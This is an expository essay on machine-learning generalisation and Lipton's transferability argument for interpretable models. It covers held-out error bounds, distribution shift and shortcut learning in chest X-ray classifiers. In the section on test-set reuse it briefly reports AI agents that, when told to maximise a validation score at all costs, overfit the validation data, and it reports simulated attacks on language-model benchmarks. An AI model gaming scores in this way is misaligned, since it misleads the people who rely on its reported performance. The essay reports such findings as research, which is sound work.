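# Generalisation in machine learning and in people, and what transferability asks of interpretable models

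## The argument from human generalisation to interpretable models

Generalisation means applying what one has learned from particular cases to new ones. In machine learning the word has a narrow, measurable sense. Researchers train a model on some of their examples and say that it generalises if it does well on the rest. Outside the field people use the word more broadly, for example to describe how someone who learned to drive in one country copes on the roads of another.

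One argument for interpretable models starts from the gap between these two senses. Interpretable models are, loosely, models whose workings a person can follow or for which someone can give usable explanations. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) used the term transferability for the hope that interpretability will give people models that keep working in unfamiliar conditions, or at least a way to judge beforehand whether they will.

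### Training data, held-out data and the generalisation gap

Most machine learning in practical use is supervised learning. An algorithm takes a large collection of inputs, each paired with the right answer (the label), and produces a model that predicts the answer for a new input. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known example. The input is a chest X-ray, the label is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not, and the model returns a probability of pneumonia. The model is a 121-layer neural network, and training adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it) so that the probabilities move towards the labels.

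A large enough network can store the answers to its training examples. The textbook chapter *Generalization*, in Dive into Deep Learning, compares this to a student who memorises the answers to old exam papers and cannot answer a new question. Success on the training examples therefore proves little, so researchers first split their data at random and keep some examples, called held-out data, only for scoring. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this split as the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Rajpurkar and colleagues, for example, split ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. They assigned 28,744 patients to training, 1,672 to a validation set for choosing among versions of the model, and 389 to a final test. No patient appeared in more than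 one part, so the model could not score well by recognising a chest it had already seen.

The split yields two measurements. Write *f* for the model and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as a prediction departs from the label. The training error is the average loss over the *n* training examples:

$$R_{\text{train}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

The generalisation error is the loss that the same model would average over an endless stream of fresh examples from the same source. A source has a distribution, *P*, which is the pattern of how often each kind of input and answer occurs in it:

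$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell\big(f(x),y\big)\big]$$

Nobody knows *P* exactly, so practitioners estimate this second quantity by the average loss on held-out data. The generalisation gap is the difference between the training error and the held-out error. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a later chapter of the same textbook, explains that a wide gap is the usual sign of overfitting.

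Lipton writes that researchers judge generalisation error by the gap between training error and held-out error, which confuses the gap with the held-out error itself. Suppose one X-ray model errs on 30 per cent of both its training images and the held-out ones, while another errs on none of its training images and 5 per cent of the held-out ones. The first model has no gap but is much worse. A hospital cares about the held-out error. The gap matters to the people training the model because it measures how much the training error understates the held-out error. This confusion doesn't weaken Lipton's argument, since both quantities depend on held-out data from the original source.

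### What "interpretable" loosely means

Lipton found that researchers used "interpretable" to mean at least two things. One is transparency, which means that a person can understand how the model works. A formula that adds up twenty weighted measurements is transparent in a strong sense because a reader could work through every step by hand, which nobody could do with CheXNet. The other is post-hoc explanation, which accounts for an output after training without revealing the whole mechanism. Rajpurkar and colleagues supplied one for CheXNet, a heatmap that marks the areas of the X-ray that counted most towards the diagnosis.

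People can explain their decisions only post hoc. A radiologist can say why a shadow looks like pneumonia but cannot show how their brain reached the diagnosis. Lipton points out that people may use separate processes to make decisions and to explain them.

### Lipton's argument in four premises

Lipton presented the paper at a 2016 workshop on human interpretability in machine learning. Researchers were calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant or why it mattered. Lipton criticised this and set out to separate their motives from the properties they claimed for their models. Transferability, the subject of section 2.3, is one of the motives, along with trust, causality and informativeness.

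In a short passage, Lipton contrasts the random split with people, who have "a far richer capacity to generalize" and carry skills into unfamiliar situations. Lipton adds that practitioners already use models for work that calls for this capacity, either because the environment changes over time or because using the model alters it. The examples are a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk, images that someone has altered imperceptibly to make a classifier err, and, in the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, borrowers who work to raise their credit scores.

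As first published, the passage stops there, without a sentence on how interpretability would help. The link comes from the opening of the section around it. Anyone who asks for an interpretation, Lipton reasons there, must think that predictions alone do not suffice, and one reason they may not suffice is that the conditions of use differ from the conditions of training. The magazine version traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between test-set performance and the real costs of deployment. With that link restored, the argument has four premises:

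1. A held-out score is evidence only about data like the training data.
2. People use models on data that differ from the training data.
3. People carry learned skills into unfamiliar situations, and models do so much less.
4. Understanding a model would help to supply what the score leaves out, or to check for it.

The conclusion is that transferability is one reason to want interpretable models. Lipton reports this as a motive in the literature and does not try to prove that interpretability provides transferability. He asks anyone who offers post-hoc explanations to set a clear objective and show evidence that the explanations achieve it.

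Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that a hospital buying an X-ray model lacks evidence about how it will perform on the hospital's own patients. This would be true even if people transferred their skills poorly. The comparison with people adds a standard to aim at and some reason to think that better transfer is possible. Only premise 4 connects the problem to interpretability, and there are other possible remedies. The hospital could label a few hundred of its own X-rays and test the model on those. Lipton leaves room for remedies of this kind, and names richer objectives and performance metrics as a direction for future work. The human example doesn't support premise 4 either, because by Lipton's own account people have none of the forms of transparency, so their ability to transfer skills can't depend on anyone understanding the mechanism behind it.

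### How the premises stand at the outset

Premise 1 follows almost directly from the definitions. Held-out data estimate the error under *P* because they come from *P*. If another hospital's images follow a different distribution *Q*, the model has a different error there, and the held-out score sets no limit on it without an assumption about how *P* and *Q* relate. *Dive into Deep Learning* states plainly that nothing can be inferred about *Q* without such an assumption. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, reviewed three mathematical theories of generalisation and concluded that they cover training and test data from one distribution, and that no general guarantee exists beyond it.

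The magazine version of Lipton's paper describes a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on them may learn to call every orange object a basketball. It will also do well on held-out photographs from the set, because they contain no other orange objects. The next section explains what a held-out score guarantees and after which changes the guarantee no longer holds.

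Tuberculosis detection from chest X-rays shows how much the difference in premise 2 can matter. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) trained a standard image network to detect the disease on 5,280 X-rays from the TBX11K dataset. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Over five training runs, the average AUROC was 0.999 on held-out TBX11K images and 0.629 on each of two outside collections. The outside collections should, if anything, have been easier, since they compare tuberculosis only with normal X-rays, while TBX11K also includes people with other illnesses. When the team removed all possible duplicates across the collections and retrained the model, the outside figures rose to 0.733 and 0.678,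 still far below the score on TBX11K. The study used one training recipe, and a better one might reduce the drop in performance.

Other teams have also seen performance fall with other networks. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that networks did well on the collection they were trained on but consistently poorly on others. The size of the drop depended more on the pair of collections than on the network's design. In one case, a network trained on ChestX-ray14 detected about one in a thousand of the positive cases in another collection.

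Not every measure falls, though. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on ChestX-ray14 and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. For one network, AUROC averaged over the findings that the sites shared fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where the labels were probably cleaner. The cut-off above which the network reports a finding transferred much less well. The network detected under 1 per cent of edema (fluid in the lungs) cases at Stanford, compared with 42 per cent on ChestX-ray14. A model can therefore rank patients in roughly the right order at a new hospital and still miss nearly all the patients who have a condition.

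The Max Planck essay describes a similar split in the comparison of models. Accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets, but the ranking of models often does. The ranking does not always hold, and a later section covers models that perform equally well on held-out data but differently in new settings, meaning places, times or uses whose data follow a different distribution.

Lipton states premise 3 in one sentence and cites nothing for it. Ilievski and colleagues give a fuller version. They write that people learn from a few examples and cope with noise and unfamiliar data because evolution and experience have given them strong prior expectations about how objects and other people behave. They say statistical models mostly pick up correlations and struggle outside the range of their training data. In their perspective paper, they bring together other people's findings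 and report no experiments of their own. They also acknowledge that people overgeneralise too, for instance in stereotypes.

The familiar comparisons between models and experts do not settle which generalise better. CheXNet beat the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia, by 0.435 to 0.387 on the F1 score, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. But all 420 test images came from ChestX-ray14, so the result does not show how well the model or the radiologists would have done on images from elsewhere.

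Premise 3 also combines two claims, one about how well people transfer what they learn and one about how much worse models do, and either could be true without the other. Psychologists' long study of how well people apply what they have learned to new problems bears on the first claim. Experiments that gave people and image classifiers the same altered pictures bear on the second. Another section discusses whether the comparison is fair, given how much more experience people bring to such tests, and whether it still holds for 2026 models.

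Premise 4 contains two hopes. One is that an interpretable model will itself transfer better, perhaps because a rule simple enough to read is less likely to depend on accidental patterns in the training data. The other is that a reader could foresee the model's failures. Someone who found that the basketball classifier used colour alone would know not to use it in a greengrocer's, however high its held-out score. This second hope is more modest, and it requires faithful explanations, meaning ones that describe what the model actually computes. Lipton warns that post-hoc explanations can be plausible but misleading, especially when their designers aim to satisfy the audience.

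Early evidence on heatmaps is discouraging. Chapagai and colleagues took an error detector based on the model's confidence and added a measure of how much each heatmap concentrated on the chest. This never raised the detector's AUROC by more than 0.011 at any hospital. But heatmaps are only one kind of explanation, and to test premise 4 fairly, we first need to state exactly what a transferable interpretable model would have to do. Later sections develop that statement, compare how interpretable and opaque models perform in new settings, and examine recent attempts to predict a model's behaviour on unseen data from its internals.

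## What a held-out score guarantees, and which changes void it

A held-out score supports a precise claim about a model's performance on future data from the same source, with a calculable margin of error. If the source changes, the kind of change determines how much of that claim still holds.

### Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed model

Take a classifier *f*, and score each held-out example 1 if *f* gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. With this loss, the generalisation error $R_P(f)$ is the probability that *f* errs on a fresh example from the distribution *P*. It is also called the risk of *f* under *P*. The measured error $\hat R_n(f)$ is the share of mistakes among *n* held-out examples. Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality in 1963 that limits how far apart the two are likely to be. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024), in *A framework for supervised learning*, apply it to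 a fixed classifier:

$$\Pr\Big[\big|\hat R_n(f)-R_P(f)\big|\ge\epsilon\Big]\le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

The left side is the probability that an unlucky draw of held-out examples puts the measured error at least ε away from the true one. Setting the right side equal to a tolerated risk of failure δ and solving for ε gives the margin:

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. With 10,000 held-out examples, ε is the square root of 3.69/20,000, or about 1.4 percentage points. A measured error of 5 per cent then puts the true error between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* notes that many popular benchmarks have test sets of about 10,000 examples, even though thousands of papers a year report improvements of one point or less.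 For an error rate measured on 420 images, the size of CheXNet's final test, the margin would be 6.6 points.

The formula does not depend on the model's design or on the shape of *P*. A network with millions of parameters has the same margin as a coin toss, because the inequality treats the model as fixed and only the sampling as random. The inequality does require that the held-out examples be independent draws from the distribution the claim is about, and that they played no part in choosing the model.

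Held-out examples fail to be independent more often than one might expect. ChestX-ray14 holds several images of many patients, and a model that misreads one image of a patient will probably misread the next. Suppose 10,000 held-out images come from 2,500 patients, four images each, and the model gets each patient's images all right or all wrong. The hospital then has only 2,500 independent draws, so the margin doubles to 2.7 points.

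### Choosing a model by its test score

Researchers rarely test a single model. If a team fixes *m* models in advance, tests them all on the same held-out data and reports the best, the margin has to allow for any one of them having been lucky. Bloch and colleagues add up the *m* small probabilities of failure and get

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln m+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The logarithm keeps the price low. With 10,000 examples, a thousand models widen the margin from 1.4 to 2.3 points.

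Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that when a team looks at one score before designing the next model, that model depends on the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly. Part of a good score may come from fitting quirks of the test examples.

Reusing test data has usually done little harm in practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred contests on the platform Kaggle. It compares rankings on data that contestants had consulted repeatedly with rankings on data used only once, and finds little evidence of substantial overfitting. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks and deliberately chose each model's training settings by its test score. Compared with choosing on separate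 validation data, this raised average test accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and task. On each task, the same model ranked first with either method. Their search picked at random among 30 settings, and a more extensive search could do more harm.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) offer the explanation that overfitting depends on how many different models the feedback could have led to. They had AI agents develop models and told them only whether each attempt beat the previous best. With 50 attempts, there are about 14 million ways to arrive at a seventh improvement. The margin depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only about 16, so with 5,000 validation examples it is 4.7 points for the seventh improvement, against 2.4 for the first model. The agents did as well with this one-bit feedback as with full scores. When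 the team instead gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was over 10 per cent better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

Benchmarks that report many scores may be easier to exploit. Allouah and Duchi simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks, showing the attacker either a score for each task or a single combined score. Averaged over the benchmarks, the attacker ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95 per cent of trials with separate task scores and in 49 per cent with the combined score. They leave open how often ordinary development comes close to such an attack.

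For most published scores, then, reuse probably costs a few points at most. A change in who the patients are can cost far more.

### The same model on a different mix of patients

Suppose an X-ray model misreads 2 per cent of images taken in the radiology department and 30 per cent of images taken at the bedside with a portable machine. At the hospital that supplied the training data, 90 per cent of images are taken in the department, so the model's error rate there is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 per cent. A second hospital has sicker inpatients and takes half its images at the bedside, so the model's error rate there is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 30 = 16 per cent.

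The model has not changed, and it is as accurate as before on each kind of image. With 10,000 held-out images, Hoeffding's margin around 4.8 per cent runs from 3.4 to 6.2 per cent. The 16 per cent figure is far outside that range, which applies only to the first hospital's mix of images.

If the first hospital had published the error for each group, the second could have predicted its own 16 per cent error by counting its portable images. This prediction would be rougher than the overall score because only 1,000 of the 10,000 held-out images come from group B, which gives that group's 30 per cent error a margin of 4.3 points. The prediction would also fail if the second hospital had a third kind of image, or if its bedside images were harder to read. And somebody has to think of dividing the images by machine, since the overall error of 4.8 per cent does not show that the groups exist. Such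 groups often arise because a model relies on a shortcut, a rule that works on the training source and fails elsewhere, which the next section covers.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Researchers classify shifts by which part of the distribution moves. The probability of meeting input *x* together with label *y* can be split in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

With *P* for the training distribution and *Q* for the new setting, the three standard kinds are these:

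| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)\neq Q(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)$ | A cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs meets cartoons |
| Label shift | $P(y)\neq Q(y)$ | $P(x\mid y)=Q(x\mid y)$ | A disease becomes rarer but looks the same on X-rays |
| Concept shift | $P(y\mid x)\neq Q(y\mid x)$ | Possibly $P(x)$ | Psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis |

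The move from a 90/10 to a 50/50 mix is a covariate shift if the image shows which machine took it and the same image still means the same diagnosis. The first hospital's labels are then enough to work out the second hospital's error. Each example from the first hospital gets the weight $w(x)=Q(x)/P(x)$, which is 0.5/0.9 for group A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for group B. The weighted error is 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) × 2 + 0.1 × 5 × 30 = 16 per cent.

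Real images don't come sorted into two groups, so practitioners estimate the weights. A common method, described in Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and convert its probabilities into weights. This works only if every kind of new input also occurs among the old ones. The same chapter describes a start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, so a random split of those samples would have produced an excellent held-out score. Reweighting could not have corrected that score, because the data contained no healthy older men to give more weight to.

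Label shift can make a test's positive results less reliable without changing its error rate. For example, a test might have 90 per cent sensitivity (it flags 90 per cent of ill people) and 90 per cent specificity (it clears 90 per cent of healthy people). Among 1,000 patients of whom half are ill, it flags 450 ill people and 50 healthy ones, so its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are ill, is 90 per cent. Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where 5 per cent are ill, it flags 45 ill people and 95 healthy ones, so its positive predictive value falls to 45/140, or about 32 per cent. The test's error rate is 10 per cent in both groups, but at the clinic, calling everyone healthy would give an error rate of 5 per cent.

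The clinic can work out its own prevalence (the share of patients who are ill) without labels, provided the shift is purely a label shift. The test flags 14 per cent of its patients. If π is the prevalence, then 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.14, so π is 5 per cent. Dive into Deep Learning extends this calculation to any number of categories and calls the assumption of label shift its strongest condition. The assumption fails if the clinic sees milder cases and the test catches only 60 per cent of them, and then a prevalence of 8 per cent also produces 14 per cent flagged.

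Concept shift is the hardest to detect. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example in which the pictures stay the same but every label flips, so that all cats now count as dogs. A model's error would go from 5 per cent to 95 per cent, and no number of unlabelled pictures would reveal the change. In practice, concept shifts are milder and often gradual, and updating the model on newly labelled data can keep up with them.

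The reversed world also shows why no guarantee can cover every possible new setting. Every classifier is wrong half the time when its errors are averaged over the original world and the reversed one. Ilievski and colleagues cite the general form of this result, the no-free-lunch theorem, by which all learning systems generalise equally well without prior knowledge when their performance is averaged over all distributions. Likewise, people's prior expectations help only because they mostly match the world.

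Unlabelled inputs from a new hospital can therefore reveal some shifts but not others. Given enough of them, they reveal a covariate shift, because a classifier trained to tell old images from new will beat chance. They usually also reveal a label shift, because a hospital with fewer ill patients has fewer ill-looking images. The images alone don't show which of the two occurred. A concept shift stays hidden unless the inputs change along with it. A detected shift can also be harmless, for instance when the two hospitals print different stamps in the corner of the image and the diagnostic model ignores them.

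### Feedback, gaming and adversarial examples

Some concept shifts happen because people use the model. The pneumonia model in Lipton's passage on transferability learned from hospital records to predict which patients would die, and it assigned a lower risk to those who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the records had survived more often because doctors treated them more aggressively. Held-out records from the same hospital would have shown the same pattern. But if the hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatic patients would have received less of it, and their survival rate would have changed.

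Labelling local data in advance helps with many other shifts but not this one, because those labels describe patients whom doctors treated without the model. Only a trial of the model in use can produce data from the distribution it will face. Feedback can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Lipton mentions crime forecasts that send more police to certain neighbourhoods. Police record more crime where they patrol more, so the forecasts may look accurate partly because people acted on them.

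People scored by a model may also change their behaviour to improve their scores. Lipton's example is the credit rating, which is meant to indicate how likely someone is to repay a loan. One input is the debt ratio, the share of available credit that a person is using. Someone who owes $4,000 against a limit of $8,000 has a ratio of 50 per cent. If they get the limit raised to $16,000, the ratio drops to 25 per cent and their rating improves, but they are no better able to repay. As more borrowers do this, a low ratio becomes a weaker sign that someone will repay than it was in the training data. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Moritz Hardt cites Goodhart's law, a warning against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measure, for the same problem among researchers who compete for test scores.

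The credit case is directly relevant to whether interpretability will help models transfer. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit scores, trains its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. According to Lipton, FICO gave interpretability as a reason for using this method. It did not prevent gaming, and a score is probably easier to game when people know what goes into it. But a lender who can read the formula can see which inputs borrowers can change and give those less weight.

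Lipton's imperceptibly altered images are adversarial examples, inputs that someone has changed on purpose to make a model err. He observes that such errors are not overfitting in the classical sense, because the networks that make them do well on ordinary held-out images. A held-out score averages over the inputs that *P* produces, and *P* almost never produces the altered ones. The error that matters against an attacker takes the worst small alteration *r* of each input, up to some size ρ:

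$$R_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\rho}\ell\big(f(x+r),y\big)\Big]$$

The risk under attack can never be lower than $R_P(f)$, since an attacker may leave an input alone, but a good ordinary score doesn't limit how high it can be. More held-out data would only give a more precise estimate of $R_P(f)$.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what one would need to know to carry a score from one setting to another. They consider models that sort inputs into two categories and come from a fixed class *H*, for example all formulas that add up twenty weighted measurements and compare the sum with a cut-off. For every model *f* in the class,

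$$R_Q(f)\;\le\;R_P(f)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q)+\lambda$$

The source error $R_P(f)$ is the error in the original setting, which held-out data estimate to within Hoeffding's margin.

The distance $d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q)$ measures how much the disagreement rate between two models in *H* can change from one setting to the other. Half the distance is the largest such change over all pairs of models. If two models disagree on 1 per cent of images at the first hospital and on 20 per cent at the second, half the distance is at least 19 percentage points. Disagreement between models involves no true labels, so unlabelled images from both hospitals are enough to estimate the distance. Ben-David and colleagues preferred it to the usual distance between distributions because the usual one cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples and also counts differences that no model in the class could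 respond to.

The best joint error λ is the lowest total error that any single model in the class achieves across the two settings:

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in H}\big[R_P(h)+R_Q(h)\big]$$

The proof uses the model *h*\* that reaches this minimum. In the new setting, *f* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree, so $R_Q(f)$ is at most $R_Q(h^*)$ plus the rate at which they disagree there. That rate exceeds the rate in the original setting by at most half the distance. In the original setting they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most $R_P(f)+R_P(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these up gives the bound. If the source error is 5 per cent, half the distance is 19 points and λ is 3 per cent, the error at the new hospital is at most 27 per cent.

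The reversed world of cats and dogs shows why the bound needs λ. The pictures are identical in both worlds, so the distance is zero. Without λ, the bound would therefore limit a model with a source error of 5 per cent to a target error of 5 per cent. But a model that labels a picture correctly in one world labels it wrongly in the other, so any model's two errors add up to 100 per cent, and λ is 1. With λ included, the bound allows a target error of up to 105 per cent, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

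λ contains $R_Q(h)$, the rate at which a model's answers differ from the true labels in the new setting. The same unlabelled pictures are compatible with labels that make λ zero and with labels that make it 1. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) derives a different bound and meets the same obstacle: *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) has a corresponding term that nobody can control or estimate without labels from the new setting. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes constructed cases in which the source error and the distance between inputs are both small and the model still performs badly in the new setting. It also reports a way of estimating λ once some labels from there exist.

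Without such labels, people have to assume that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that moves to a new user, where the assumption is that users generally agree on what counts as spam, which is reasonable. For X-rays, whether λ is small depends on whether the two hospitals label the same picture the same way, and a radiologist who knows both hospitals can judge this better than any calculation on the images.

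Even the distance is hard to estimate in practice, and the full theorem adds an allowance for estimating it from samples. For the formulas with twenty measurements, this allowance is about 82 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled examples from each setting, and about 10 with a million from each. Neural networks belong to far larger classes and need far more data. The bound is therefore more useful for showing what transfer depends on than for certifying a particular model.

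Using only simple models, which are often the easiest to read, affects two terms in the theorem's bound. A smaller class contains fewer pairs of models that could disagree, so the distance is never larger and is easier to estimate. But the best model in a small class may perform poorly in one or both settings, which raises λ. The theorem doesn't settle which effect is greater.

A few labels from the new setting remove much of this difficulty. If a hospital labels 300 randomly chosen X-rays of its own, it can apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to $R_Q(f)$ and estimate the model's error there to within 7.8 points, without knowing the distance or λ. Ben-David and colleagues also show how to use such labels in training, by minimising a weighted mixture of the errors on old and new data. The best weight depends on the distance and on the numbers of old and new examples.

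### Testing on many settings

A developer who wants to sell a model to hospitals everywhere cannot collect labels from each one first. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) note that it is impossible to find the model with the lowest worst-case error over all possible settings without restricting how the settings may differ. They propose treating settings as random draws from a larger population and aiming for a model whose error stays below some level in, say, nine out of ten settings.

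This restores the logic of held-out data, with whole hospitals in place of single images. If a developer tests a finished model at 100 randomly chosen hospitals, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 13.6 points for its average error across the population of hospitals. With five hospitals, the margin is 61 points. Each hospital counts as one draw, so adding images per hospital does not change these margins. They are worst-case margins, and they shrink if the model's error varies little between hospitals. The guarantee from Eastwood and colleagues also needs many settings to become tight, although their method did well in experiments with fewer. The test hospitals also have to be a fair sample of those that will buy the model, and hospitals that volunteer and have good digital archives may not be.

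## Why models with the same test score behave differently in new settings

A held-out score measures how often a model makes mistakes on data from the same source as its training data. It doesn't show which features of the input the model used to get answers right. Two models can get nearly the same score with quite different rules, and no one can tell from the scores alone which rule will fail when the data change.

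### Sorting cows from camels by the background

Suppose a team trains two models to tell cows from camels in photographs. In its collection, 95 per cent of the cows stand on grass and 95 per cent of the camels stand on sand. The first model looks only at the ground and calls every animal on grass a cow, so it is right on 95 per cent of held-out photographs. The second looks only at the animal's shape. Some animals are half hidden, so it is right 93 per cent of the time, whatever the ground.

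A team that selects by held-out score will pick the background model. In a zoo where both animals stand on concrete, or in a region where each is as common on grass as on sand, that model's accuracy falls to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, while the shape model's stays at 93. A bigger test set from the original setting would have made the team more certain that the background model was the right choice.

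Nor would it help to let one model use both cues. If the two cues err independently, they disagree on about 11 per cent of the photographs, and the background is right in 59 per cent of those disagreements. The most accurate way to combine two yes-or-no cues on this source is therefore to follow the background every time. (Real cues come in degrees, so real networks usually mix them.)

About 500 in every 10,000 held-out photographs show an animal on the unusual ground. A team that scored those photographs separately would find that the background model gets 0 per cent right and the other model 93 per cent. As with the portable X-rays, though, someone must first think to separate them, and if every cow in the collection stood on grass and every camel on sand, there would be no such photographs to score.

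Robert Geirhos and colleagues named this pattern shortcut learning in 2020. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) paraphrases their definition as deep networks' tendency to rely on rules that work on benchmark data but fail when conditions change.

### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave an early large demonstration with chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They rebuilt CheXNet and trained it on images from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the source of ChestX-ray14. They used 3,807 images from Indiana only for testing. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's images, 1.2 per cent of the NIH's and 1.0 per cent of Indiana's. Most Mount Sinai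 images came from inpatients too unwell to go to the radiology department, and the hospital's labels also counted cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

| Training data | AUROC on held-out images from the same source | AUROC at the other training hospital | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
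| Both together | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The pooled model scored 0.931 on the combined images, but 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, about the same as the single-hospital models. AUROC is calculated from pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, and the higher combined score came from pairs that spanned the two hospitals. About 91 per cent of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of the others came from the NIH. A rule that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, therefore orders 73 per cent of pairs correctly and ties on another 25 per cent. Ties count half, so its AUROC should be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested this rule and measured 0.861.

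A network can easily learn to recognise which hospital an image came from. One that the team trained to do this correctly identified 99.95 per cent of the NIH images and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai's. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and hospitals use different tokens. Covering the token would not solve the problem, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. Training at a single hospital doesn't fully solve it either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient from emergency images without error on 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients.

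To test whether a pneumonia model would use such differences, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on held-out images | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
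| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Each time the held-out score rose, the Indiana score fell. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the confidence intervals around its scores reach about 0.09 either way. The pooled model in the earlier comparison also had the best Indiana score of the three, at 0.815. So the shortcut clearly inflated that model's held-out score, but there is no sign that pooling made the model perform worse elsewhere than training at one hospital did.

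### COVID-19 X-rays and the left–right marker

In 2020 several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. The teams had often taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. In a 2021 account by the University of Washington's Allen School, Joseph Janizek calls this worst-case confounding. Any difference between the collections then predicts the disease perfectly, just as the background would identify the animal if every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand.

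DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a training set. The positives were 408 images, originally from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the negatives came from ChestX-ray14. Networks trained on this set did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data showed a similar drop when tested on the first set, although the team had expected the Spanish data to be safer for training because its positives and negatives came from the same region.

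The team tested two other possible causes of the drop. One was that large networks are especially prone to shortcuts, but a smaller network and a logistic regression on ready-made image features did no better. The other was that the Spanish labels meant something different, because they came from laboratory tests and some infected patients have clear lungs. The drop remained when the team relabelled the Spanish images, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of disease.

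The researchers then edited individual X-rays. Swapping the left–right markers between a positive and a negative image raised the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image about a million-fold and lowered them for the positive image about 280-fold. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the odds. These edits show that the network used the marker and the patient's position, but they don't measure how much of its overall score depended on those features.

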